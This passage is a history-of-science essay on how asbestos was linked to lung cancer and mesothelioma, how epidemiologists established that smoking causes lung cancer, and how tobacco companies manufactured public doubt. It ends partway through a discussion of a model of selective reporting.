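From the mid-1930s doctors in several countries described lung cancer in people with asbestosis, and in 1943 Germany began to compensate workers for it. British experts remained divided. Cureton (1948), in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung*, attributed this to the small number of asbestos workers and the shortage of published autopsies. In 1949 Merewether compared the few available cases of asbestosis with cases of silicosis, the lung scarring that stone dust causes. Pathologists had found lung cancer in 31 of 235 people with asbestosis (13 per cent) but in only 91 of 6,884 with silicosis (1.3 per cent), a tenfold difference that scarring alone could not explain.

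Richard Doll, an epidemiologist already known for his work on smoking, supplied stronger evidence after Turner Brothers asked him in 1953 to study deaths at the Rochdale factory. He followed 113 men who had worked in the dusty areas for at least 20 years and compared their deaths with the number expected from the rates for all men. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected. Eleven of them had lung cancer, against 0.8 expected, and Doll put the risk at about ten times normal. Smoking was unlikely to explain so large a gap, because most men in the general population smoked too.

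Doll published in 1955 and added that the risk seemed to be falling among men who had spent less time in the old conditions. He had little way of knowing how far it would fall. Anyone with 20 years' exposure in 1955 had started by 1935, and most had started before the rules took effect. Men who had worked only under the new rules were just reaching the age at which the disease tends to appear, so he could not yet tell from them whether the new conditions were safe.

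A study of a slow disease always measures the conditions of twenty or more years ago. By the time the results are published, factories have usually reduced their dust, and the owners can say that the results describe the past. Testing the new conditions takes another twenty years, during which the factories change again. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Murray had already pointed to improved conditions in 1906, and in 1964 researchers who had followed up the Rochdale workers reported that the special dangers to life might have been "completely eliminated".

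A study of American naval shipyards during the Second World War had the same flaw. It found only three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes, and concluded that the work was safe below a certain level of dust. But *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure. Merewether had found no cases among people who had worked for so short a time, even in very dusty factories.

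The practical remedy is to treat a study like this as uninformative about long-term risk, and to assume that less dust reduces the danger without eliminating it. If the new conditions turn out to be safe, any further precautions will have been unnecessary. Regulators would also have had to impose those precautions without being able to show, for two decades, that they were justified.

### Why experts accepted one cancer faster than the other

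In the mid-1950s Dr Sleggs, who practised near the asbestos mines of South Africa's Cape Province, noticed several cases of mesothelioma, a tumour most doctors never saw. He sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner, and the two toured the mining areas asking families and workmates where the patients had lived and worked. Their paper, *Diffuse pleural mesothelioma and asbestos exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (1960), described 33 cases, all but one with probable exposure to blue asbestos. Gee and Greenberg give the figure as 47 cases, all but two with exposure. Some patients had never worked in a mine but had played on the waste dumps as children.

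The study had no control group but hardly needed one, because mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos and doctors rarely saw it elsewhere in the country. Other studies soon confirmed the link. In London, Newhouse examined 76 cases from one hospital's records and found that more than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. In the United States, Irving Selikoff was refused company records and used a trade union's instead. He examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339. The workers' lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. By 1964, four years after Wagner's paper, most experts accepted that asbestos caused the tumour.

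Asbestos also causes many more lung cancers than mesotheliomas, according to Klebe and colleagues, but a lung cancer caused by asbestos looks the same as any other. By the 1950s cigarettes were causing so many lung cancers that the asbestos cases were hard to pick out. The two causes also act together. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1979 study in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10. If 10 in every 100,000 people with neither exposure die of lung cancer each year (an invented figure), the death rates are as follows.

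| Deaths per 100,000 a year | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 10 | 100 |
| Asbestos | 50 | 500 |

Asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by 5, from 100 deaths to 500, which is 50 times the background rate. If the two risks added instead, asbestos would cause the same 40 extra deaths among smokers as among non-smokers, for a total of 140, or 14 times the background. (Adding 5 and 10 to get 15 counts the background twice.)

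This makes blame difficult to divide. Without asbestos, 400 of those 500 deaths would not have happened, and without cigarettes, 450 would not have. The two numbers add to more than 500 because most of the deaths needed both causes. A company could truthfully say that a dead worker would probably have lived if he had not smoked, though he would probably also have lived if he had never breathed its dust.

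Researchers still disagree about how the lung cancer risks from asbestos and smoking combine. Klebe and colleagues favour a model in which the risks multiply, and a pooled analysis of 14 studies with more than 17,000 lung cancer patients supports this, at least for men. But in a study of North American insulators without asbestosis, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 3.6, smoking alone by 10.3 and the two together by only 14.4, which is close to what adding the separate risks would give. Among insulators with asbestosis, the two together multiplied the risk by 36.8.

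British compensation rules reflected how hard it was to attribute lung cancer to asbestos. After Doll's paper, the government took about 30 years to accept asbestos-related lung cancer as an industrial disease, and then only in workers who also had asbestosis.

### What the companies knew

Much of the evidence about the companies comes from lawsuits. *Magic mineral to killer dust* (Tweedale, 2001) draws on a vast archive from Turner & Newall, which owned Turner Brothers, that American litigation made available. *Protecting the workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) reports that by the 1940s the leading firms knew of an unusual rise in lung cancer deaths among their workers. The industry also had two unpublished American reports of excess cancers in mice that had breathed asbestos dust. Turner Brothers ran three investigations of its own around Rochdale and found no link with lung cancer, but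 the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". When Doll did find a link, the directors tried to stop him from publishing.

The record for the early 1930s is more favourable to the firms. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector who was by then advising the unions, praised the ventilation at Rochdale and thought the new rules might almost eliminate the disease. Manufacturers could sincerely have believed the same at the time, but that belief was no longer reasonable after 1955, when they had Doll's figures.

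The asbestos industry kept growing even after the mesothelioma evidence was accepted in 1964. World production peaked only in 1976, according to Lemen and Bingham in *A Case Study in Avoiding a Deadly Legacy in Developing Countries*. Britain's limit on factory dust, introduced after 1969, took no account of the cancers. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to ban such a valuable and often irreplaceable material in all circumstances. Asbestos was hard to replace in fire protection and brakes, but many American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s. Asbestos stayed cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness, which fell mainly on workers, their families and the health service. Industry cartels also worked to slow the spread of substitutes.

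A study written for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace was campaigning on the issue, and the estimate depends on how fast builders would have switched to other materials. But the basic reasoning is sound, because most of the asbestos that harmed people went into use after the main dangers were known.

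### Bans, and the deaths still to come

France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain and the European Union followed in 1999, and the EU gave member states until 2005 to comply. Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The appeal judges found no proof that workers could use asbestos safely under controls, and held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. Canada adopted its own ban in 2018.

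In the United States, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1991. The court held that the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, a requirement that Congress removed in 2016. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that American industry still imported. The ban covers gaskets, some vehicle brakes and filters used to make chlorine, with phase-out periods of months to years (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule but dropped the plan that July.

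Chemical trade associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, while unions and health groups sued because it left out other types and uses of asbestos. On 19 November 2026 the same court that had overturned the 1989 ban dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The steelworkers' union, for instance, had described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. The ban stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. Another panel had already struck down a similar EPA rule that year.

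Even a complete ban reduces deaths slowly. Gee and Greenberg reproduce a 1999 chart in which British mesothelioma deaths rise and fall after asbestos imports, peaking 50 to 60 years later. Imports were highest in the 1960s and early 1970s. Official statistics show deaths levelling off at about 2,500 a year in the 2010s and then starting to fall, which roughly matches the timing in the chart.

Mines still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year, about half of it in Russia, and most of it goes into building materials in Asia. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. Those deaths are mostly due to dust inhaled from the 1970s to the 1990s. A builder who first cuts an asbestos roofing sheet in 2026 may not fall ill until the 2060s.

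## How was smoking shown to cause lung cancer before anyone knew the mechanism?

In England and Wales, lung cancer killed 612 people in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill gave these figures in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the British study that did most to direct suspicion at cigarettes. Some experts thought the rise might only reflect better diagnosis, with doctors now identifying cancers they would once have recorded as bronchitis. But the statistician Percy Stocks found that recorded deaths had increased as quickly in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities.

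If the rise was real, cigarettes were only one of several possible causes. Cars were filling the streets with exhaust, and councils were covering the roads with tar. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that Doll and Hill, who both smoked, at first expected road tar and exhaust to be the main causes. They knew that the products of burning coal caused more cancer than tobacco tar when painted on the skin of mice.

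Cigarettes were also hard to suspect because so many men smoked, 80 per cent of them in Britain in 1950 according to Kinlen (2005) in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*. A doctor who noticed that his lung cancer patients were smokers had learned little, since most of his other patients smoked too. The long delay between starting to smoke and developing cancer also hid the connection, since a man who died of lung cancer in 1947 might have started smoking before the First World War. Doll and Hill found no simple match over time between tobacco consumption and lung cancer deaths, which had risen much faster.

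### The German studies

Researchers got past these difficulties by comparing people with lung cancer to similar people without it. Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, did this in 1939. Only 3 of his 86 male patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men of similar ages. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger reported from Jena that 3 of roughly 100 lung cancer patients had been non-smokers, compared with 16 per cent of men they surveyed in the town.

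*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts that German scientists noticed both papers, but English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war. Doll and Hill cited Müller but thought his study was too small to be conclusive. *Medicine and the Public* reports that when the British cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway linked lung cancer to cigarettes in 1947, his work had little influence because few people then accepted statistical correlation as an explanation of disease.

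### The hospital study of 1950

Between April 1948 and October 1949, twenty London hospitals told Doll and Hill about their cancer patients. Four hospital social workers interviewed these patients and, for each one with lung cancer, a patient without cancer of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. In this kind of study, called a case-control study, researchers start with the disease and look back for its cause. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

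| Men | With lung cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |
| Total | 649 | 649 |

The two groups look almost the same at first, since over 95 per cent of each had smoked. The difference is in the non-smokers. Among the men without cancer there were 23 smokers for every non-smoker. If smoking had nothing to do with lung cancer, the men with the disease should have had about the same ratio, but they had 324 smokers for every non-smoker. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the odds ratio:

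(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) = 323.5 ÷ 23.0 ≈ 14

Doll and Hill couldn't measure anyone's risk directly, because they had decided how many people with and without cancer to interview. But the odds ratio still estimates a smoker's risk as a multiple of a non-smoker's. Suppose London had 23 male smokers for every male non-smoker, and each smoker was 14 times as likely as a non-smoker to get lung cancer. There would then be 23 × 14 = 322 smokers with the disease for every non-smoker with it, which is almost what Doll and Hill found. The estimate works as long as the disease is rare and the comparison patients smoked about as much as other Londoners.

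The figure of 14 is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer. With four, it would have been 7. The 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 3 to 59. Still, chance alone would produce a table this lopsided less than once in a million tries. Doll and Hill did not report the ratio. A year later, Jerome Cornfield, an American government statistician, showed how to use this kind of ratio to estimate risk.

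A bigger worry was that the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and might have questioned them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at 209 patients who the interviewers had thought had lung cancer but who turned out not to have it. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too. Instead, their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

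The risk also rose with the amount smoked. Among the male smokers, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of those without. But smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other smokers to say they inhaled (62 per cent against 67 per cent), which Doll and Hill admitted was the opposite of what anyone would expect. They also had no evidence about which substance in smoke might cause cancer. The only candidate chemists had found was arsenic, perhaps from insecticide sprayed on the crop.

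An American study published a few months earlier had found much the same pattern. Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily, reported that 1.3 per cent of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 per cent of other hospital patients. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957. Most doctors were slower to change their minds. Thun writes that they saw the 1950 studies as provocative but not conclusive, and resisted the idea because most of them smoked.

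### Following doctors forward

Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember and on a fair choice of people to compare them with. Doll and Hill avoided relying on either by asking healthy people about their smoking and then recording who died. In late 1951 they wrote to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace through the medical register, and 40,701 sent usable replies. By the first report, in 1954, 36 of the men had died of lung cancer, and all 36 had smoked. After four and a half years, lung cancer deaths had risen to 84, enough to compare death rates among men aged 35 and over.

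| Cigarettes a day, or the same weight of tobacco | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 1 to 14 | 47 |
| 15 to 24 | 86 |
| 25 or more | 166 |

The heaviest smokers died of lung cancer about 24 times as often as non-smokers. But even among them, only about one man in 600 died of it in any year, which helps explain why a doctor could treat smokers for a whole career without noticing the link.

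Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, objected that studies like this might have recruited unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time as the selection effect wore off. Zwahlen (2009) reports in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that the gap instead grew wider.

### Fisher's objection

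Ronald Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics, was the most formidable critic. He had developed the theory of the randomized experiment, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Fisher argued that smokers had chosen to smoke rather than being assigned to at random, and that whatever led them to smoke might also have made them prone to cancer. He smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but neither fact makes his argument wrong.

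In letters that he reprinted as *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), Fisher proposed that a person's genes might influence both smoking and lung cancer. He had evidence for the influence on smoking. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 12 pairs (24 per cent) had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (about half). When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other, Fisher produced British data on 27 identical pairs, most of them girls, who had been raised apart. Twenty-three pairs had similar habits, about the same proportion as among identical twins raised together.

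He also offered a genetic explanation for the evidence on dose. If a gene gives people both a taste for tobacco and a tendency to cancer, those it affects most will smoke more and develop more cancer. People who find it easy to stop may be genetically closer to non-smokers, which would also explain their lower death rates. He argued that these findings only restated the original association.

Fisher obtained the original counts from Doll and Hill's hospital study and calculated that, if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men who inhaled should have had lung cancer, but only 399 did. He wrote that if a correlation was enough to prove that cigarettes caused cancer, Doll and Hill should also announce that inhaling prevented it.

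Fisher said that the statistics had made a good case for further investigation and that overconfidence was now getting in the way of it, but he did not claim that his own theory was true. His position was reasonable in 1950 but much weaker by the time he published it. His twin data showed that genes affect smoking, but he had no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer. Later, larger American studies also found more lung cancer among men who said they inhaled deeply.

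### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959 Cornfield and five colleagues, including Wynder, published a long review of the evidence, *Smoking and lung cancer*. They accepted that a hidden factor might exist and asked how strong it would have to be to explain the link, which can be worked out with simple algebra.

Assume that Fisher is right and smoking does nothing. Call the risk of lung cancer without the gene *b*, and the extra risk for people who carry it *d*. A share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers carry it. The average risk in each group is then:

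- smokers: *b* + *s* × *d*
- non-smokers: *b* + *n* × *d*

If nobody without the gene gets lung cancer, *b* is zero, and smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk equals *s* ÷ *n*. If *b* is more than zero, it adds the same amount to both risks, which brings the ratio closer to 1. For example, adding 1 to both parts of 9 ÷ 1 gives 10 ÷ 2, or 5. The ratio of the risks can therefore never be larger than *s* ÷ *n*. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

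This condition is very hard to meet. If 10 per cent of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 90 per cent of smokers would have to carry it, and if more than 11 per cent of non-smokers did, the condition could not be met even if every smoker carried it. These figures assume the most favourable case, in which the gene is the only cause of lung cancer. If the gene instead made the disease 20 times as likely, and 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it, 87 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. Cornfield and his colleagues put the risk for the heaviest smokers at about 60 times that of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them.

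As Ding and VanderWeele (2014) explain in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, the gene would also have to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Even in the most favourable case for Fisher, where every smoker carries the gene and no non-smoker does, the difference between the groups can be no larger than the effect of the gene itself.

Fisher turned out to be partly right. In 2012 researchers confirmed that variants in one region of chromosome 15 affect both smoking and lung cancer. But Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, point out that two copies of a risk variant raise the odds of lung cancer only 1.7 times among people who smoke the same amount. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, this would make smokers only about 1.7 times as likely to get lung cancer. The observed difference was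 far greater. In a large American study published in 1964, Cuyler Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers of similar age, background and health. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that in 122 pairs only one man died of lung cancer, and that he was the smoker in 110 of them.

Under Cornfield's inequality, critics who blamed a hidden factor had to name one strong enough to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, and nobody could. The inequality does not prove that no such factor exists. Fisher, who died in 1962, never replied to it, according to Schield's *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (1999).

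The argument helps much less when an effect is small. Zhang and Small describe a study in which pregnant women who drank two or three cups of coffee a day had 2.3 times the usual risk of an underweight baby, with a margin of error that went down to 1.1. A very modest confounder could produce an increase that small, and a later trial that switched women to decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight. Needleman faced the same difficulty in showing that lead lowered children's IQ scores. A large effect can also mislead if researchers overlook something important. Linus Pauling reported that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with 50 for others, but randomized trials found no benefit. Doctors had apparently classed the vitamin C patients as terminal at an earlier stage of illness than the others.

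The timing of the epidemic was also evidence against Fisher. Genes do not change across a population in 50 years, so they couldn't have caused the rise in lung cancer, and *Causation, mediation and explanation* argues that this effectively refuted him. Fisher had anticipated the objection and replied that one cause might explain the rise and another the difference between smokers and non-smokers. He added that smoking had recently grown much faster among women, while lung cancer had grown faster among men. But that comparison ignores the long delay between starting to smoke and developing cancer. Most women old enough to get lung cancer in 1950 had never smoked or had only recently started, as Doll and Hill had already noted. Women's death rates rose steeply in later decades.

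A few scientists still disputed the link. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, argued that recorded lung cancer had risen in both sexes at nearly the same time, although women took up cigarettes about 30 years after men. Better diagnosis would affect both sexes at once and could explain part of this pattern, but it could not explain why doctors diagnosed lung cancer at a higher rate in smokers than in non-smokers during the same years.

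### Hill's considerations

Another objection, that most smokers never get lung cancer, rests on a misunderstanding of what a cause is. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case of disease as something without which the case would not have occurred when it did, if other conditions were the same. A cause in this sense may produce disease only in combination with other causes, as smoking and asbestos often do.

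In 1965 Hill set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and his colleagues had worked through several of them six years earlier.

| Consideration | What it asks | Smoking and lung cancer by 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | About ten times |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Yes, in several countries and with different methods |
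| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to only one disease? | No, smokers also had more heart disease, bronchitis and other cancers |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Yes |
| Plausibility | Does it make biological sense? | Probably, since tobacco tar caused tumours in mice |
| Coherence | Does it fit other known facts? | Yes, cigarettes and then lung cancer became common in men first |
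| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Doctors who stopped smoking had lower death rates |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Soot and coal tar cause skin cancer |

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints could settle the matter alone, and that none was indispensable, though a cause must obviously come before its effect. Smoking's effects, for example, are not specific to one disease, because smoke contains thousands of chemicals and reaches many organs. Hill also warned against demanding plausibility, since what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. Investigators could therefore establish the cause without knowing the mechanism.

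He also thought that actions that would burden people more should require stronger evidence. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might justify replacing a probable carcinogen at work. He wanted very strong evidence before making people stop smoking cigarettes they enjoyed.

Biologists worked out the mechanism gradually. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported producing cancers on the backs of mice by painting them with tar from a smoking machine. This showed that the tar could cause cancer in an animal, but not how. The clearest molecular evidence came in 1996, 46 years after the hospital study, when Mikhail Denissenko, Gerd Pfeifer and colleagues studied benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke. The body turns it into a compound that sticks to DNA. In human cells, the compound attached to a gene that normally suppresses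 tumours, at the same spots where that gene is often damaged in lung cancers.

### The 1964 report and after

Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer. In the United States, Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed a committee of scientists to review all the evidence, and the U.S. Public Health Service published the committee's findings in January 1964 as *Smoking and Health*. The committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men and have a far greater effect than any other factor. It thought the more limited data on women pointed the same way.

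Across seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers, with ratios from 4.9 to 20.2 in individual studies, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee behind the first report dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that found no extra deaths among its own workers, who smoked heavily. The company had not recorded which workers smoked, and it had compared them with the general population, which includes people too ill to work. The committee was cautious about other diseases. For example, it found no established link with stomach cancer, which the 2004 report added to the list of diseases that smoking causes.

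Smoking declined slowly. American consumption peaked in 1963 at more than 4,300 cigarettes per adult a year and did not fall by half until around 2000. Because the population was growing, the total number sold kept rising until 1981. Addiction and the industry's campaign to keep the evidence in doubt both slowed the decline. Kinlen reports that the share of men in Britain who smoked had fallen from 80 per cent in 1950 to under 30 per cent by 2005.

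The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. Most governments rely on taxes, advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free laws. The strongest recent measures are meant to end sales one generation at a time. Since November 2025 the Maldives has banned the sale of tobacco to anyone born in 2007 or later, however old they become. The British government introduced a bill in 2024 to do the same for people born in or after 2009. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect.

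## How did tobacco companies keep a settled question open?

By the time the Surgeon General's committee reported in 1964, the tobacco companies had spent ten years teaching the public to doubt such a report. The lead industry had controlled the evidence by paying Kehoe to produce nearly all of it. The cigarette makers could not do this because Doll, Hill and Wynder did not work for them, so they worked to influence how people understood the evidence, and much of what they told people was true.

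### The "Frank Statement"

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read magazine in the world, published an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later newspapers across the country reported that Wynder and his colleagues had produced cancers in mice with tobacco tar. That month the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The companies agreed that none would advertise a brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what", a phrase from a planning memo quoted in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's judgment on the campaign. Any company that boasted of a safer cigarette would have been admitting that the others were dangerous.

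On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text, puts the advertisement's audience at 43 million. The companies told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof that smoking was one. They promised to pay for research and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

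Several of these claims were defensible at the time. Some eminent scientists did doubt the link, and even Gladys Kessler, the trial judge who later ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), found that scientists reached no consensus until 1964. The companies also wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", which is much harder to defend. They had already documented a large number of carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which quotes Kessler's findings at length. This evidence did not prove that smoking caused cancer in people, but it gave the companies no grounds for reassuring the public.

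Hill & Knowlton ran the promised research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose offices were one floor below its own in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. C. C. Little, a well-known geneticist, became the committee's scientific head. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable studies and questioned the others.

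Some of the tobacco industry's money supported sound science. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway report that the industry backed Wilhelm Hueper, a government scientist who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was useful to the tobacco companies because it gave people something else to blame for the disease.

Other money went to "special projects", which company lawyers directed in order to get helpful results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies then cited the scientists they had paid as if those scientists were independent. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines the lawyers' role in choosing research, partly using documents from an anonymous source.

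### "Doubt is our product"

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo assessing how much damage the coming Surgeon General's report would do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that senior executives knew smoking was dangerous before the report came out.

Six years later, someone at the same company proposed adding arguments about health to cigarette advertisements. The proposal contains the best-known sentence in the tobacco archives, "Doubt is our product", and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the writer also hoped that a controversy would let the company put across "the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may have believed that such facts existed, but the plan did not depend on that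 belief.

In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, described a "holding strategy" that the companies had used for nearly twenty years. He wrote that it created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". The companies did not have to persuade anyone that cigarettes were safe, because someone who enjoys smoking and finds it hard to stop needs only a reason to put off the decision. A senior Philip Morris executive wrote that the strategy gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale".

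Executives also flatly denied the harm. In a 1971 television interview, Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, denied that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, William Kloepfer, warned its president that a court might find that they were making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

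### Light cigarettes

Filters and "light" brands gave worried smokers an alternative to quitting. A machine that took puffs of a fixed size measured less tar and nicotine from these cigarettes, and the companies advertised the results. But people smoke for the nicotine, so if each puff contains less, they puff more often, inhale more deeply, cover the ventilation holes with their fingers or smoke more cigarettes.

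In an invented example, a smoking machine draws 15 milligrams of tar and 1 of nicotine from a regular cigarette, and 9 milligrams of tar and 0.6 of nicotine from a light one. A smoker used to three regular cigarettes in an evening takes in 3 milligrams of nicotine and 45 of tar. To get the same nicotine from light cigarettes, he has to smoke five, which give him the same 45 milligrams of tar even though the advertised figures are accurate.

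The companies understood this by the late 1960s and early 1970s, before most health officials did. William Farone, whom Philip Morris hired in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, testified that his supervisors tried to keep the company from acknowledging it in public.

### The judgment of 2006

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for half a century about disease, addiction, light cigarettes and second-hand smoke, though she did not accept every allegation. Philip Morris said the evidence did not support the ruling (*Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Los Angeles Times). But on appeal, the companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies were not challenging any of her findings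 of fact. The appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after her ruling, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network. The racketeering law allows judges only to prevent future fraud, so the companies did not have to give up past profits or pay for programmes to help smokers quit.

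The tobacco companies partly defended themselves by arguing that the public already knew about the dangers, so nothing the companies said could have mattered. They used a similar argument against individual smokers who sued. The historian Robert Proctor, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), summarized it as "everyone knew but no one had proof". The D.C. Circuit ruled that a false statement counts as fraud if it concerns something a reasonable buyer would think important. The government did not have to show that anyone had bought a cigarette because of the statement. The case therefore established what the companies knew and did, but not how many people smoked for longer as a result.

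### How true results can mislead

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether a campaign could mislead people with only genuine results.

1. Scientists compare an old treatment, which they know works half the time, with a new one. The new one is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.
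2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, those who think it is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old one and learn nothing new.
3. The scientists share results with their colleagues, and everyone adjusts their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, do no research. They listen to some of the scientists and adjust their confidence in the same way.
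5. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

For cigarettes, the old treatment represents leaving smokers alone and the new one represents acting against smoking. Nobody in the model fakes or hides anything, and the scientists share all their results. Yet in many runs the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

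The propagandist depends on other people's studies being misleading by chance, which happens more often when the studies are small. Suppose the new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and scientists have 1,000 patients to test it on. A study misleads if fewer than half of its patients recover.

| How scientists divide 1,000 patients | Chance that a given study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
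|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 | 16.6% | About 17 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 1 study of 1,000 | Less than one in a billion | None |

With a hundred small studies, the propagandist can share about 17 that point the wrong way. Only about 36 per cent of the patients in those 17 recovered. If there are ten larger studies instead, usually none of them point the wrong way.

The policymakers also hear from scientists directly, so the outcome depends on which side supplies more evidence. Suppose ten scientists each test the new treatment on ten patients per round. If the policymakers are deciding between a cure rate of 60 per cent and one of 40 per cent, each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of recoveries and failures matters. An average study has 6 recoveries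 and 4 failures, a surplus of 2 recoveries. The studies the propagandist passes on have, on average, a combined surplus of 4.7 failures per round.

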